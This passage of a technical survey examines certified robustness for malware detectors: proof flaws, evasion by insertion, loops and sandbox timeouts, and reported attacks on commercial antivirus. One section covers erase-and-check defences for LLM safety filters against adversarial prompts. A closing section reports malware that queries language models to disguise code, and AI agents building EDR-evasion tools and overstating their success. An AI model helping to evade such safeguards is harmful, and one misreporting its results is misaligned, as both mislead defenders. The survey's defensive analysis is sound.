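Saha and colleagues include inserted bytes in their threat model if the bytes form one block. The proof doesn't support this in general, because it counts the windows the block touches and assumes that the others stay the same. Appending bytes changes no existing window except the last, partly filled one. But inserting a single byte at the start of the file changes every window, as it does in the non-negative MalConv, so the limit on Δ no longer applies.

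The verdict may still stay the same, but the tests suggest that insertion near the start is dangerous when there are few windows. With eight windows, appending up to 10 KB of chosen bytes let 7% of malware evade the detector, while extending a header at the start of the file let 78% evade it. Saha and colleagues suggest that the shift in later windows explains the difference. With 24 windows, both attacks succeeded only 1% of the time. But these attacks targeted the base classifier and did not deliberately try to change every window, which Saha and colleagues consider difficult but feasible.

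Gibert and colleagues reduce the problem by aligning the file before cutting it. They use much smaller windows, called chunks, of 512 to 4,096 bytes. The detector pads the headers and each section with zeros until each fills a whole number of chunks. If the attacker then adds a new section, appends data or extends an existing section at its end, the chunks of the other sections keep their contents. An insertion in the middle of a section still shifts everything after it in that section. A trace has no sections to align, so one extra call at the start would shift every window of calls.

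Added content is cheaper to withstand than replaced content. A new chunk gives the benign side a vote without taking one from the malicious side, so it reduces the lead by one instead of two. For p added bytes and chunks of z bytes, Gibert and colleagues require

n_m − n_b ≥ ⌈p/z⌉ + 1.

The lead this formula requires is one vote too small. Suppose a section has 912 bytes and the chunk size is 512, so the section fills one chunk and 400 bytes of a second. Both chunks are classified as malicious, giving a lead of 2. If an attacker adds 200 bytes to the end, the formula requires a lead of 2 and certifies the file. But the new bytes alter the second chunk and spill into a third, and if both are classified as benign, the benign votes win 2–1. Changing the second chunk's vote reduces the lead by two, so the right-hand side should be ⌈p/z⌉ + 2. Adding a section also changes the file's header, which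 can reduce the lead by two more for each header chunk affected. These changes matter little for a 1 MB file, which has 2,048 chunks of 512 bytes, but they could invalidate certificates for very small files.

The table gives certified accuracy for MalConv with 512-byte chunks. This model correctly labelled 96.1% of unaltered test files, all of which were 1 MB or smaller.

| Size of the change, as a share of the file | One replaced block | Added content |
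|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 65.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

For a 1 MB file, 10% is about 100 KB, compared with a median radius of 137 bytes for random deletion. Chunk voting can also do better than random deletion against scattered replacements. If all 2,048 chunks of a 1 MB file vote malicious, an attacker has to change more than 1,024 of them, so replacing any 1,024 bytes can't change the verdict as long as the section boundaries stay the same. Random deletion at a rate of 99.5% can't certify more than 138 bytes. However, chunk voting can't certify against a single insertion or deletion inside a large section, which random deletion handles easily.

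Such high accuracy with small chunks is surprising, since Saha and colleagues lost eight points by going from 4 windows to 24. A single chunk is much less reliable than a whole file, but Gibert and colleagues point out that the vote makes up for most of this. Each file has hundreds or thousands of their chunks, compared with at most 24 of the larger windows Saha and colleagues used. The two studies also used different collections of files, so chunk size may not explain the whole difference.

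### Chunk voting under attack

An attacker can defeat chunk voting by adding as much benign content as the file already has. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their test detection fell sharply once the added code matched the original in size. That isn't an extreme amount, since GAMMA's median change in the random deletion experiments was 2.10 MB, larger than any file in this collection.

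Chunk voting did well against smaller additions. One test combined several attacks, opening a gap after the headers, extending the spaces between sections, adding five sections of benign content and appending 10,000 bytes. The ordinary MalConv detected 33.0% of 500 malware samples, a version with random deletion detected 66.0%, and chunk voting detected 85.2%. The certificate had guaranteed 81.6%, so a stronger attack of the same size could not have lowered detection much further.

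The comparison with random deletion is doubtful. Gibert and colleagues say they followed the original paper in deleting each byte with 3% probability, but that paper's tests against attacks used 97%. If they did use 3%, the version they tested kept nearly the whole file in every copy and could not have certified even a one-byte change.

Comparisons with monotone detectors have a similar problem. Adding content should not lower a monotone detector's score, yet in tests by Saha and colleagues, GAMMA evaded a non-negative MalConv 45.5% of the time and the ordinary MalConv 24%. Gibert and colleagues write that the non-negative model from the 2019 evasion competition was faulty because its developers trained it with a softmax output, which compares separate scores for malware and benign software. This supports the suspicion that the competition's model was never monotone. The MalConv that Saha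 and colleagues describe also ends in a softmax, so their non-negative version may have had the same fault.

### Scores that change slowly

A detector doesn't need a vote if a single edit can only change its score a little. Let g(x) be the margin by which the winning label's score exceeds the runner-up's. If one edit can change g by at most G, then r edits can change it by at most rG, and the certified radius is

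⌊g(x)/G⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A margin of 5 with G = 2 gives a radius of 2. Mathematicians call G a Lipschitz constant. Once training has fixed it, the detector gets a certificate from the same single run that produces the verdict.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) built such a network for text, called LipsLev, in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. It turns each character into a vector, slides filters along the text, sets negative results to zero, adds up what remains and applies weights to the totals. To find G, they bound how much each step can magnify a difference and multiply the bounds together. Levenshtein distance isn't defined for the sequences of vectors in the middle steps, so they use the related ERP distance there. Replacing one vector with another counts as the distance between them, and inserting or deleting a vector counts as its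 length.

On a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the best network labelled 74.8% of texts correctly. LipsLev certified 38.80% of texts against any one-character edit and 13.93% against any two. Checking every one-character edit by brute force, up to 85,686 per text, showed that 62.07% of texts were robust to them all. LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with about 29 seconds for brute force.

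Keeping G small greatly reduces accuracy. On short film reviews, the same kind of network reached 86% to 89% with ordinary training, but G was too large to certify anything. With G held at 1, accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%, not far above the 55.7% that always giving the same answer would achieve.

The theorem behind LipsLev also has a flaw. Inserting a vector of zeros adds nothing to the ERP distance, but it separates neighbours inside every filter window that spans the insertion point, and the filter's output can change considerably. Suppose a long text alternates between A and B, whose vectors are the single numbers +1 and −1. A filter ten characters wide takes half the first number minus half the last, so its output alternates between +1 and −1. Nine windows span the point just after some A in the middle of the text, and with negatives set to zero, their outputs add up to 5. After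 one character is inserted there, ten windows contain it, eight of them output zero, and the total is 1. The score has changed by 4, but the formula for G gives 2.

The bound is correct for substitutions, which change one position in each window and leave the neighbours in place. For insertions and deletions in a network with one filter layer, multiplying G by the filter's width is enough to make the bound valid. With the ten-character filters used on the news articles, this correction would probably remove nearly all the certificates. The theorem doesn't prove the published percentages, though they may still be right for those texts, since at distance 1 they are well below the brute-force figure.

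Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested their method only on text and only with networks that have one filter layer. The method does not extend to transformers, and filters as wide as MalConv's 500 bytes would need a much larger correction.

### Shuffling the sequence

Under edit distance, reordering can count as a large change, since moving a block of k elements can take 2k edits. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) instead measure reordering by adding up how many places each word has moved. In the toy trace (open, read, encrypt, write, remove), swapping the last two calls moves each by one place, for a total of 2. Moving "remove" to the front takes only two edits but gives a total of 8, because "remove" moves four places and the other four calls move one place each.

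Their detector classifies many copies of the text in which the words have been shuffled within groups, and takes a vote. Zhang and colleagues treat each word's random shift as uniform over a range of 2λ places. If an attacker moves the words by a total of R places, the distribution of shuffled copies changes by at most R/(2λ). The winning label can lose that much of the vote and the runner-up can gain as much, so with vote shares p_A and p_B the verdict holds for

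R ≤ λ(p_A − p_B).

The largest setting in the experiments shuffles the whole text of n words, so λ is n/2 and the radius is at most n/2. Moving one word from the end of the text to the start changes the words' positions by a total of 2(n − 1), about four times that radius.

In this case the formula is far too conservative. If the detector shuffles the whole text at random, two texts with the same words in different orders produce the same distribution of copies, so no reordering can affect the vote. The verdict depends only on how often each word occurs, which is true of any detector that withstands unlimited reordering. On film reviews, a detector built on the language model BERT had a certified accuracy of 91.8% with whole-text shuffling, against an ordinary accuracy of 91.5%, so word order evidently adds little on that task. Canali and colleagues similarly found that call order added little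 to malware detection when their patterns included the calls' arguments.

Text-CRS also offers certificates for deleted, substituted and inserted words. The deletion certificate limits the number of words removed and the total distance that words then move. The substitution limit depends on how far down a list of synonyms each replacement is, not on the number of words replaced. For insertion, the detector treats every text as having a fixed length, so an inserted word pushes the last one out. After allowing for the change in order, the certificate limits the distance between the new word's vector and that of the word it pushed out, rather than the number of insertions. It may therefore cover one inserted word and not another, whereas an edit-distance certificate for a single insertion has to cover every word in the vocabulary.

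Huang and colleagues make this objection in *AdaptDel*, writing that certificates of this kind "typically fail to cover edit distance perturbations of any magnitude". The 90.8% certified accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report for insertion on film reviews does not mean that 90.8% of reviews tolerate any one added word. This gap would be serious for a malware detector, because an attacker chooses the added calls for their effect on the score and has no reason to prefer calls with similar vectors.

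*CertTA* (2025), a later system for network traffic, also combines different kinds of change. The attacker can pad or delay packets in a sequence, or insert dummy packets. Padding and delay are numerical changes, so it makes sense to limit their size, while inserting a dummy packet is a discrete change. CertTA randomises both kinds together and derives a certificate for the combination.

### Erasing and checking

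If the attacker can only insert elements, and at most d of them, the defender can try removing them. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) does this for chatbot requests, where the detector is a safety filter that labels requests as harmful or harmless. The method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the request and on every version with up to d tokens (words or parts of words) erased. It blocks the request if the filter labels any of them harmful.

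If the attacker adds at most d tokens, one of the versions is the original. The same proof applies to Chen and colleagues' simpler PDF defence, which removed one branch at a time. The guaranteed detection rate is the filter's rate on unaltered harmful requests, and the guarantee needs no assumption about how the filter works. It covers only harmful verdicts, which suits malware detection.

The number of versions depends on where the attacker can insert elements. The table shows this number for a sequence of 140 elements, the length of the call windows that Rosenberg and colleagues attacked.

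| Where the additions can be | Up to 3 additions | Up to 10 additions |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 11 |
| In one block anywhere | 418 | 1,356 |
| Anywhere | 457,451 | About 620 trillion |

For additions at the end, the defender only has to choose how many elements to cut. A block also has a starting point, which multiplies the work by roughly the length of the sequence. If the additions can be anywhere, the defender has to consider every choice of up to d positions out of n,

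C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

and for a fixed d this grows roughly as n^d. The attacks on traces described earlier insert calls among the existing ones, often dozens of them, so they fall in the last row. Random deletion avoids this cost by sampling thinned copies instead of listing them all, but in exchange it needs most of the copies to agree.

Checking more versions also makes false alarms more likely, because a harmless input is flagged if any of its versions is. With no limit on d, the method flags every input that contains a flagged subsequence, which is the upward closure of the original detector. A monotone detector already does this. Erasing elements can never raise its score, so checking the shorter versions would not flag any more inputs.

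Replacing one element defeats the proof however large d is, because the original is then no longer among the erased versions.

### Noise on a file's features

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code while keeping its behaviour. The detector summarises a Windows program as a list of 2,381 numbers, such as byte frequencies and details of its headers and sections, instead of reading it as a sequence. It then classifies 50 randomly altered copies of the list, each with 20% of the feature groups set to zero and numerical noise added to a tenth of the features in the remaining groups.

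The certificate uses the standard formula for image classifiers,

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a distance using the normal distribution. In Giri and colleagues' example, 90 out of 100 copies vote malicious, σ is 0.3 and R is about 0.23. This number is a straight-line distance between two lists of features. It doesn't say how many bytes or instructions an attacker may change.

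A tiny edit to the file can change its features a lot. File size in bytes is one of the features, so appending one byte changes it by 1, more than four times the radius in the example. Rescaling the features could reduce this change, but Giri and colleagues don't describe doing so.

The formula also assumes noise on every feature. Here any given feature is unchanged in about 72% of the copies (80% of the groups are kept, and 90% of their features get no noise). If its value lies next to a threshold the classifier relies on, an arbitrarily small change can flip most of the votes. The stated radius is therefore not a valid guarantee for this detector, even in feature space.

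The attack results don't fill the gap. Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a tool called PyMetaEngine, and the undefended detector caught 99.80% of it, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed one. Most of the rewritten files had almost the same features as the originals. The undefended detector did worse only when the researchers also corrupted the features directly. At the highest level of corruption, it caught 84.14%, while the smoothed detector caught 99.60%. The smoothed detector had been trained on similar corruption, which explains its advantage, and a malware author would not choose to corrupt features at random.

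## How changes to a program become edits to the recorded sequence

A certified radius is measured in changes to the detector's input, but an attacker changes the program. Appending one byte to a file can move its features outside the radius that Giri and colleagues calculate, and one small change to a program can produce hundreds of edits in its trace.

The detector gets the sequence φ(z) from program z, and a certificate at φ(z) covers an altered program z′ only if φ(z′) lies in the neighbourhood N(φ(z)). If each change to a program caused at most K edits to the sequence, a certified radius of r would cover at least ⌊r/K⌋ changes. For a file, the attacker can count the altered bytes directly, but a trace generally has no such K because the number of edits depends on how often the altered code runs.

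### Counting machine instructions

Attackers who alter working code usually replace whole machine instructions. Huang and colleagues therefore tested a version of random deletion that works on instructions instead of bytes. They used Ghidra, a disassembler, to find where each instruction begins and ends, then treated each instruction as one unit and each byte outside an instruction as its own unit. The same proof applies because it holds for sequences of any kind of element.

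The table gives the results on Sleipnir2 for any mixture of edits.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius | Share of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.9% | 6 units | 0.003% |
| 97% | 98.3% | 22 units | 0.01% |
| 99% | 97.6% | 68 units | 0.03% |
| 99.5% | 96.8% | 137 units | 0.06% |
| 99.9% | 86.1% | 689 units | 0.30% |

The radii are almost the same in instructions as in bytes, but one instruction can cover several bytes. In an example from Huang and colleagues, replacing three consecutive instructions of one, two and three bytes counts as three edits instead of up to six. Instructions on an ordinary Windows PC are at most 15 bytes long, so replacing 137 of them could change at most 2,055 bytes, far less than the median of 17.2 KB that Disp changed.

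Each byte of data outside the code is still a separate element of the sequence. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median certified radius was 0.059% of the sequence length when code was grouped into instructions and 0.056% when it was left as bytes. The similarity suggests that grouping shortened the sequences only slightly, probably because most of a typical file was data.

An instruction-level radius also depends on where the disassembler places the boundaries between instructions. Instructions vary in length, so one altered byte can make Ghidra decode the next few bytes as different instructions, or fail to recognise a stretch of code. A one-byte change could then count as many edits, so a certificate for 137 instructions doesn't necessarily cover every change of 137 bytes. Huang and colleagues attacked only the byte-level version, so they have no results for the instruction-level version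 under attack.

### One added call in a loop

Suppose the program behind the toy trace loops over 500 documents and makes the same five calls (open, read, encrypt, write, remove) for each, giving a trace of 2,500 calls. The attacker adds one call inside the loop to request the time. This single change to the program puts 500 insertions into the trace, which now has 3,000 calls.

A radius of 137 calls would cover this change only if the loop ran 137 times or fewer. With random deletion at 99.5%, even a unanimous vote for malware could fall to

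0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 8%

after 500 insertions. Replacing "write" with "append" inside the same loop would cause 500 substitutions.

The number of edits also depends on the computer the program runs on. In a sandbox with ten documents, the added call causes ten insertions, well within the radius. On an office computer with thousands of documents, the same change causes thousands, far outside it. A certificate for the sandbox trace gives no guarantee about the trace on the victim's computer.

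Attacks can also add many more calls to real programs than experiments on recorded traces suggest. *Tarallo* needed an average of 27 insertions when it edited recorded traces. When it modified the programs themselves and could lengthen a trace by up to 120%, its two versions added averages of about 219 and 406 calls. With a limit of 5%, the averages were about 18 and 22.

A monotone detector's guarantee covers any number of insertions, including those produced by a loop. Another solution is to record each distinct event only once. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used sandbox reports that do this, so 500 identical requests add at most one entry. But such a report doesn't show how often events occurred or in what order.

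A defender who wants to keep the order could instead collapse repeated blocks of calls. The original loop would then appear once, and the added request would count as one insertion. However, an attacker could vary the loop's iterations slightly so that they no longer collapse.

### Moving a block of calls

Moving a block of k calls can take up to 2k edits. If the block moves past only m other calls, moving those m calls the other way gives the same result. The edit distance is therefore at most

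2 × min(k, m).

Moving a block of 100 calls past 1,000 others can take 200 edits, but moving it past ten others takes at most 20. An edit-distance radius of 137 guarantees protection against moving any block of up to 68 calls.

The proof for random deletion gives a better result. Its bound depends on how many original elements the attacker removes and how many new ones they add, and for a moved block both numbers are k. If μ is the original share of the vote and p is the deletion rate, the share after the move is at least

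μ − 1 + pᵏ.

The bound for moving a block of k elements is the same as for k substitutions. A detector with a Levenshtein radius of 137 therefore withstands the movement of any block of up to 137 elements, even though the edit distance can reach 274. This guarantee follows from the bound that Huang and colleagues prove for individual pairs of sequences, not from the Levenshtein radius alone.

Reordering calls in a loop also takes many edits. If the program encrypts all 500 documents before it removes any of the originals, 499 "remove" calls move to the end of the trace, which can be done with 499 deletions and 499 insertions. Random deletion with a radius of 137 doesn't cover this change by either calculation. A detector that ignores the order of independent calls could cover it, but would usually need the calls' arguments to recognise them as independent.

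### Evidence beyond the detector's limit

Detectors often read only the beginning of a long sequence. MalConv can in principle handle files of any length, but Huang and colleagues cut every file at 2 MB to make training practical. Merilehto's detectors read only the first 2,500 calls of each trace.

With such a limit, insertion can act as deletion. Suppose a detector reads five calls and flags any trace in which "encrypt" comes before "remove". It flags the toy trace. If the attacker adds three requests for the time at the front, the detector reads only

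(time, time, time, open, read).

The full trace still contains all the original calls in order, but "encrypt", "write" and "remove" no longer appear in the detector's input. The attacker has in effect inserted three calls into that input and deleted three. A monotone detector has no guarantee against this, even if it gives no call a negative weight. An attacker could fill most of a 2,500-call limit by adding one call to a long loop near the start.

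Random deletion is less affected. If the detector cuts the sequence before thinning it, r insertions can push out at most r original elements, so the combined change is no worse than r substitutions. The certificate for any mixture of edits therefore still holds, but the one for insertions alone does not. In the earlier example, the insertion radius would fall from 134 to 130. If the detector instead thins the full sequence and then cuts each copy, the cutting is part of the base classifier. The proof works for any base classifier, so both radii still hold.

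A monotone detector can avoid the problem by reading the whole sequence. A detector based on forbidden subsequences needs no more memory for a longer trace. The set-based detector by Herzog and colleagues is also unaffected, as long as the software extracting the strings keeps them all.

Sandboxes also have time limits. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran each program for 150 seconds, which they describe as a lower bound on the time needed to record its full behaviour. *Tarallo* allowed 300 seconds. If a program waits before doing anything malicious, the recording may end first. An attacker can therefore delete calls from the trace by adding a delay, without removing anything from the program.

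### When two runs produce different traces

A trace depends on the run as well as the program, so we should more accurately write φ(z, e), where e denotes the conditions during that run. A certificate at φ(z, e) covers φ(z, e′) only if the second trace lies in the neighbourhood of the first.

*Tarallo* lists several reasons why runs differ, including the available memory, the state of the network, other programs and how the operating system shares time between threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Some malware also makes random choices or stays inactive for a while.

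Thread scheduling alone can change a trace by as many edits as a certified radius allows. Suppose one thread makes 100 "read" calls and another makes 100 "write" calls. In one run the calls alternate, and in another all the reads come first. The two traces are about 100 edits apart, although each thread made the same calls in both runs. Recording each thread separately would remove this difference, but would also make it easier for an attacker to evade detection by splitting behaviour between traces.

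*Tarallo* accounts for variation between runs by running each program five times before modifying it and five times afterwards for each version of the attack. One version prepared the program using only its longest recorded trace, and the other used all the recorded traces. With additions limited to 5%, 60% of the new runs evaded the detector with the first version and 87% with the second. The two versions often succeeded on different malware, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more traces.

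Variation weakens certificates but also makes evasion harder, which is one reason the attack succeeded less often on real programs than on edited recordings.

A defender could take advantage of this by running each program several times and flagging it if any trace looked malicious. If 57% of runs evaded the detector, as in one of the *Tarallo* tests, and the runs were independent, only

0.57⁵ ≈ 6%

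of programs would evade it five times in a row. The real figure would probably be higher, because some programs behave much the same way on every run. Each additional run also gives the detector another chance to raise a false alarm on a benign program.

### Calls that never reach the recording

Gimenez and colleagues note that malware may also check whether it is running in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) or being monitored. If it detects either and does nothing malicious, all its malicious calls are missing from the trace.

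A certificate can make up for calls missing from the trace only if it allows deletions and only a few calls are missing. If the remaining trace is identical to that of a harmless program, no detector that relies on the trace alone can tell the two programs apart.

Researchers try to make malware reveal its behaviour. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues removed signs of the virtual machine and filled it with documents so that it looked like an office computer. For safety, they kept it offline, so they chose three malware families that would show malicious behaviour without a network connection. *Tarallo* used a sandbox that clicked buttons for programs that needed a user. Some programs still showed only limited behaviour, and the paper's tests on modified programs excluded malware with traces of fewer than 15 calls. These choices are reasonable for studying attacks, but the results provide little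 evidence about malware that hides from a sandbox.

The recorder may miss some of the malware's function calls even when the malware does everything it was designed to do. The sandbox in *Tarallo* records just over 300 functions, and Merilehto's collection covers 59. If an attacker replaces a recorded function with an unrecorded one that has the same effect, the substitution in the program becomes a deletion in the trace. In a loop that runs 500 times, one such replacement deletes 500 calls.

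Recording more functions reduces this gap, and so does recording effects instead of calls. For example, a recorder can log each file deletion regardless of which function caused it. The defender still has to make sure that the recorder covers every way of causing the effect.

### Random deletion on recorded traces

Huang and colleagues write that random deletion is "not compatible" with dynamic detectors because an incomplete program generally cannot run. In the same paper, they suggest using random deletion to certify detectors that read call sequences. Both statements are correct, because calls can be deleted from the recorded sequence after the complete program has run.

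The detector can run the complete program once, record its trace, and then delete calls from copies of the trace. The base classifier classifies these shortened traces without the program being run again. If the detector instead deleted bytes from the program before running it, most of the altered copies would not run. Even if they did, running 5,000 copies for 300 seconds each would take more than 17 days on one machine. Because the deletions are made to the trace, the resulting certificate covers edits to the trace, not changes to the program's bytes.

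Short traces would be a problem because, at a deletion rate of 99.5%, each copy of a 140-call window would keep less than one call on average. The table shows what the formulas would give for a majority vote if every copy voted malicious.

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | Calls left from 140 | Calls left from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 14 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 13 | 7 | 500 |
| 97.5% | 27 | 3.5 | 250 |
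| 99.5% | 138 | 0.7 | 50 |

A radius of 13 would just cover *Tarallo*'s median of 12 insertions into recorded traces, and a radius of 27 would cover the average. The gap between certificates and attacks is therefore much smaller for these traces than for files, where the strongest attacks change thousands of bytes. But the attack stopped once it evaded an undefended detector, and it could add more calls against a smoothed one. The accuracy of a detector that sees only a few hundred calls from each trace is also unknown.

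### What existing schemes for dynamic detectors certify

Gimenez and colleagues describe the certification scheme for dynamic malware detectors in *Certifying accuracy, privacy, and robustness of ML-based malware detection* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2024) as limited to small changes. In this scheme, an assessor collects evidence about a detector and awards a certificate if the evidence meets chosen criteria. Unlike a mathematical robustness certificate, it does not prove that a verdict stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of an input.

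Bena and colleagues applied the scheme to their own detector and two earlier ones. Their detector measures processor and memory use, disk activity and network traffic for the whole computer instead of reading calls. It records six measurements every six seconds for a minute. It reached an accuracy of 99.75%.

Bena and colleagues required that no more than 10% of attacks succeed against two earlier detectors, MalConv and one by Rosenberg and colleagues. Published attacks had evaded them 87% and 82% of the time, respectively, so neither received a certificate for robustness. Bena and colleagues' own detector received one because they judged that an attacker would need control of the whole computer to alter its measurements. But when they altered the measurements directly, all the malware evaded detection at some settings.

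The certificate therefore depends on the claim that attackers cannot make such alterations in practice. That claim is open to doubt, because malware can easily use more processor time, send more data, or spread its work over a longer period. Producing exactly the measurements needed to evade the detector would be harder, but Bena and colleagues did not test whether modified malware could do it.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues give a more mathematical guarantee for a detector that reads sandbox reports. They call a detector p-robust if the best possible attack using a stated set of changes fails with probability p. The attacker may add any kind of entry to a report and replace most kinds, but may not replace API names or remove anything.

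To establish p, the defender has to find the best possible attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues searched for it with reinforcement learning, which improves an attack by trial and error but may miss a better one. After retraining, the attack success rate was about 0%. This is strong evidence of robustness to the attacks they tried, but it isn't a certificate for any particular report.

In their experiments, they also edited the reports instead of the programs, because they estimated that modifying and running the malware at every step would take about seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. To keep the reports realistic, they made linked changes together. For example, if they renamed a file, they changed its name everywhere in the report. One change to the program could therefore produce several changes in the detector's input, as with a call in a loop.

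Later certificates, including those by Giri and colleagues and by Herzog and colleagues, focus on static analysis. Gimenez and colleagues leave robust dynamic analysis to future work. Chistyakov and colleagues' monotone detector for execution logs is still the closest to a certified detector for recorded behaviour. Nobody appears to have published a malware detector with an edit-distance certificate for traces.

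## Choosing a threat model for a deployed detector

A defender who wants a guarantee needs a defence that covers the edits attackers can make. The table compares the main certified designs, counting edits to the detector's own input. "None" means the certificate does not cover even one such edit.

| Defence | Unit | Appending | Insertion anywhere | Deletion | Substitution | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
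| Monotone detector on a set | Features | Unlimited | Unlimited | None | None | Unlimited |
| Forbidden subsequences with gaps | Calls | Unlimited | Unlimited | None | None | None |
| Forbidden subsequences, with similar calls merged and independent calls in any order | Calls | Unlimited | Unlimited | None | Unlimited within a group | Unlimited for independent calls |
| Non-negative network on raw bytes | Bytes | Unlimited | None | None | None | None |
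| Random deletion | Bytes | 137 | 137 | 137 | 137 | One block of 137 |
| Voting on aligned chunks | 512-byte chunks | About 2,000 | None inside a section | None | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Erasing and checking | Calls | Unlimited | 2 | None | None | None |
| Scores that change slowly | Characters | Unproved | Unproved | Unproved | 2 | One swap |
| Random shuffling | Places moved | None | None | None | None | Half the length |
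| Verified training on PDFs | Branches | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1 | None | – |

The numbers depend on the input and the settings. For random deletion, the median radius of 137 bytes is for a deletion rate of 99.5% and counts all edits together. The chunk figures are for a 1 MB file whose chunks all look malicious. Erasing and checking can cover any amount of appended material by classifying every prefix, but covering two insertions anywhere in a 140-call window takes 9,871 checks. For PDFs, the proofs cover insertion and deletion separately but not together. ERDALT and noise on features are omitted because neither has a valid certificate, and nobody appears to have built the trace detector that merges similar calls and ignores the order of independent ones.

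No useful detector could have "unlimited" in every column, so the defender has to decide which gaps attackers are likely to use.

### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft reported in 2019 that its Defender antivirus had used monotone models since late 2018. At the time of the report it had three, each aimed at different attacks. They run in the cloud alongside ordinary models, and another model combines the results. Microsoft says the monotone models catch less malware overall but also catch some that the others miss. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught. This is evidence that the model was useful, but it doesn't measure how well it withstood attacks.

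The monotone models ignore digital signatures, which an attacker can also add. Microsoft says attackers had posed as legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and that the LockerGoga ransomware carried a signature from such a certificate. The monotone detector by Incer and colleagues did use signatures, but only those of particular companies that attackers could hardly imitate.

The guarantee for one part of Defender does not necessarily extend to the whole product. If the combining model also uses the ordinary models' scores, added content can lower those scores and may change the final verdict.

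### Appended strings against a commercial product

In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber evaded CylancePROTECT, a machine-learning antivirus product, by appending strings from a video game to malware. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution*, the product missed almost 90% of 384 altered samples, and all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019.

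The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, put the bypass's reported success rate at about 85% and gave Cylance's own figure as 50% (*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*, 2019). It stressed that even unsophisticated attackers could use the method on any executable they had, without rewriting it. The insertion-only threat model describes this kind of attacker.

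BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed that the method was universal and said it bypassed one component in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly still let attackers evade detection.

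A monotone constraint would have given a stronger assurance but made false alarms harder to reduce. The CERT Coordination Center says that Cylance had designed its model partly to recognise trusted software, which means letting some features make a file look less malicious. This reduces false alarms, but a monotone detector cannot do it with any feature that attackers can add.

### How common packing and sandbox checks are

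The share of malware that is packed differs greatly between platforms. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) found signs of packing in 610 macOS malware samples, or 1.36% of the malware in its collection. UPX is the only packer it names among them. Packing is more common on Windows, where attackers also use more complex packers such as VMProtect and Themida. In *EMBER2024* (2025), a large benchmark for malware detectors, the ten most common packer labels occur 97,014 times. VMProtect and Themida account for half of these and UPX for about a third, so a scanner that could unpack only UPX would not handle most of these cases.

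Measured packing rates also depend on the tool used. *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026) tested the individual rules in these tools. In one tool, a rule about section names found 77.0% of packed files, a rule about random-looking data found 68.6%, and another rule found none. Attackers can also write their own packers, which are harder to recognise, so the macOS figure may be too low.

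Estimates of sandbox evasion vary even more. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) collects several from earlier research. One study found techniques aimed at a particular sandbox in 0.03% of 901,294 samples, while a later one found that 25.56% of its samples tried to evade the same sandbox. A third found checks for virtual machines in 81.40% of 883 samples. These studies counted different techniques in different collections, and all the figures are old.

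Process injection, in which malware makes another program's process run its code, is probably just as hard to count, because the result would depend on which files the researchers had collected and whether their recorder followed the code into the other process. Defenders can learn more by counting these techniques in the malware that reaches their own users. But a low count is still weak evidence of safety, because attackers may adopt a rare technique once the common ones stop working.

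### What attackers do with language models

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers were using malware that uses AI to alter its behaviour while it runs. The May 2026 tracker describes HONESTCUE, which queries Google's Gemini model for ways to disguise its code during an attack. This amounts to a general edit attack that produces new code on demand. Google describes many such uses as experimental.

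Two other malware families in the May report, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contain large amounts of decoy code written by language models. LONGSTREAM includes 32 pieces of code that check whether the computer is on daylight saving time. The decoys leave the malicious code in place, so they count as insertions for a detector that analyses the code. If they ran, they would also insert harmless calls into the trace.

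Attackers also use language models to write new malware. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a script, probably written by a model, that gave a ransomware group access to a server for more than a week in early 2026. A separate program probably filled in details such as the session ID and the address of the attackers' server. Copies made this way differ by substitutions even if nobody is trying to evade detection, so a detector should not depend on those details.

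Sophos, a security company, found an attacker using AI coding tools to build evasion software and test it against three companies' endpoint products, which monitor computers for signs of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* reports that the attacker had built nearly 80 modules, and that people reviewed the work at each stage. The AI agents reported that the modules worked almost everywhere after repeated improvement, but Sophos said the test records did not clearly support this.

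AI can also make a program's behaviour less predictable. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which uses a vote among four language models to decide whether to steal data, inject code or make itself permanent on the computer. Its traces could contain different actions, or the same actions in a different order, on each run. The sample researchers found had placeholder access keys, and they never saw it run against a real target.

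In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security says that in her current job she has not, as far as she knows, analysed any malware written entirely by AI. But she also says that advertising fraud campaigns that once had tens of apps now have hundreds, because AI makes the content easy to produce.

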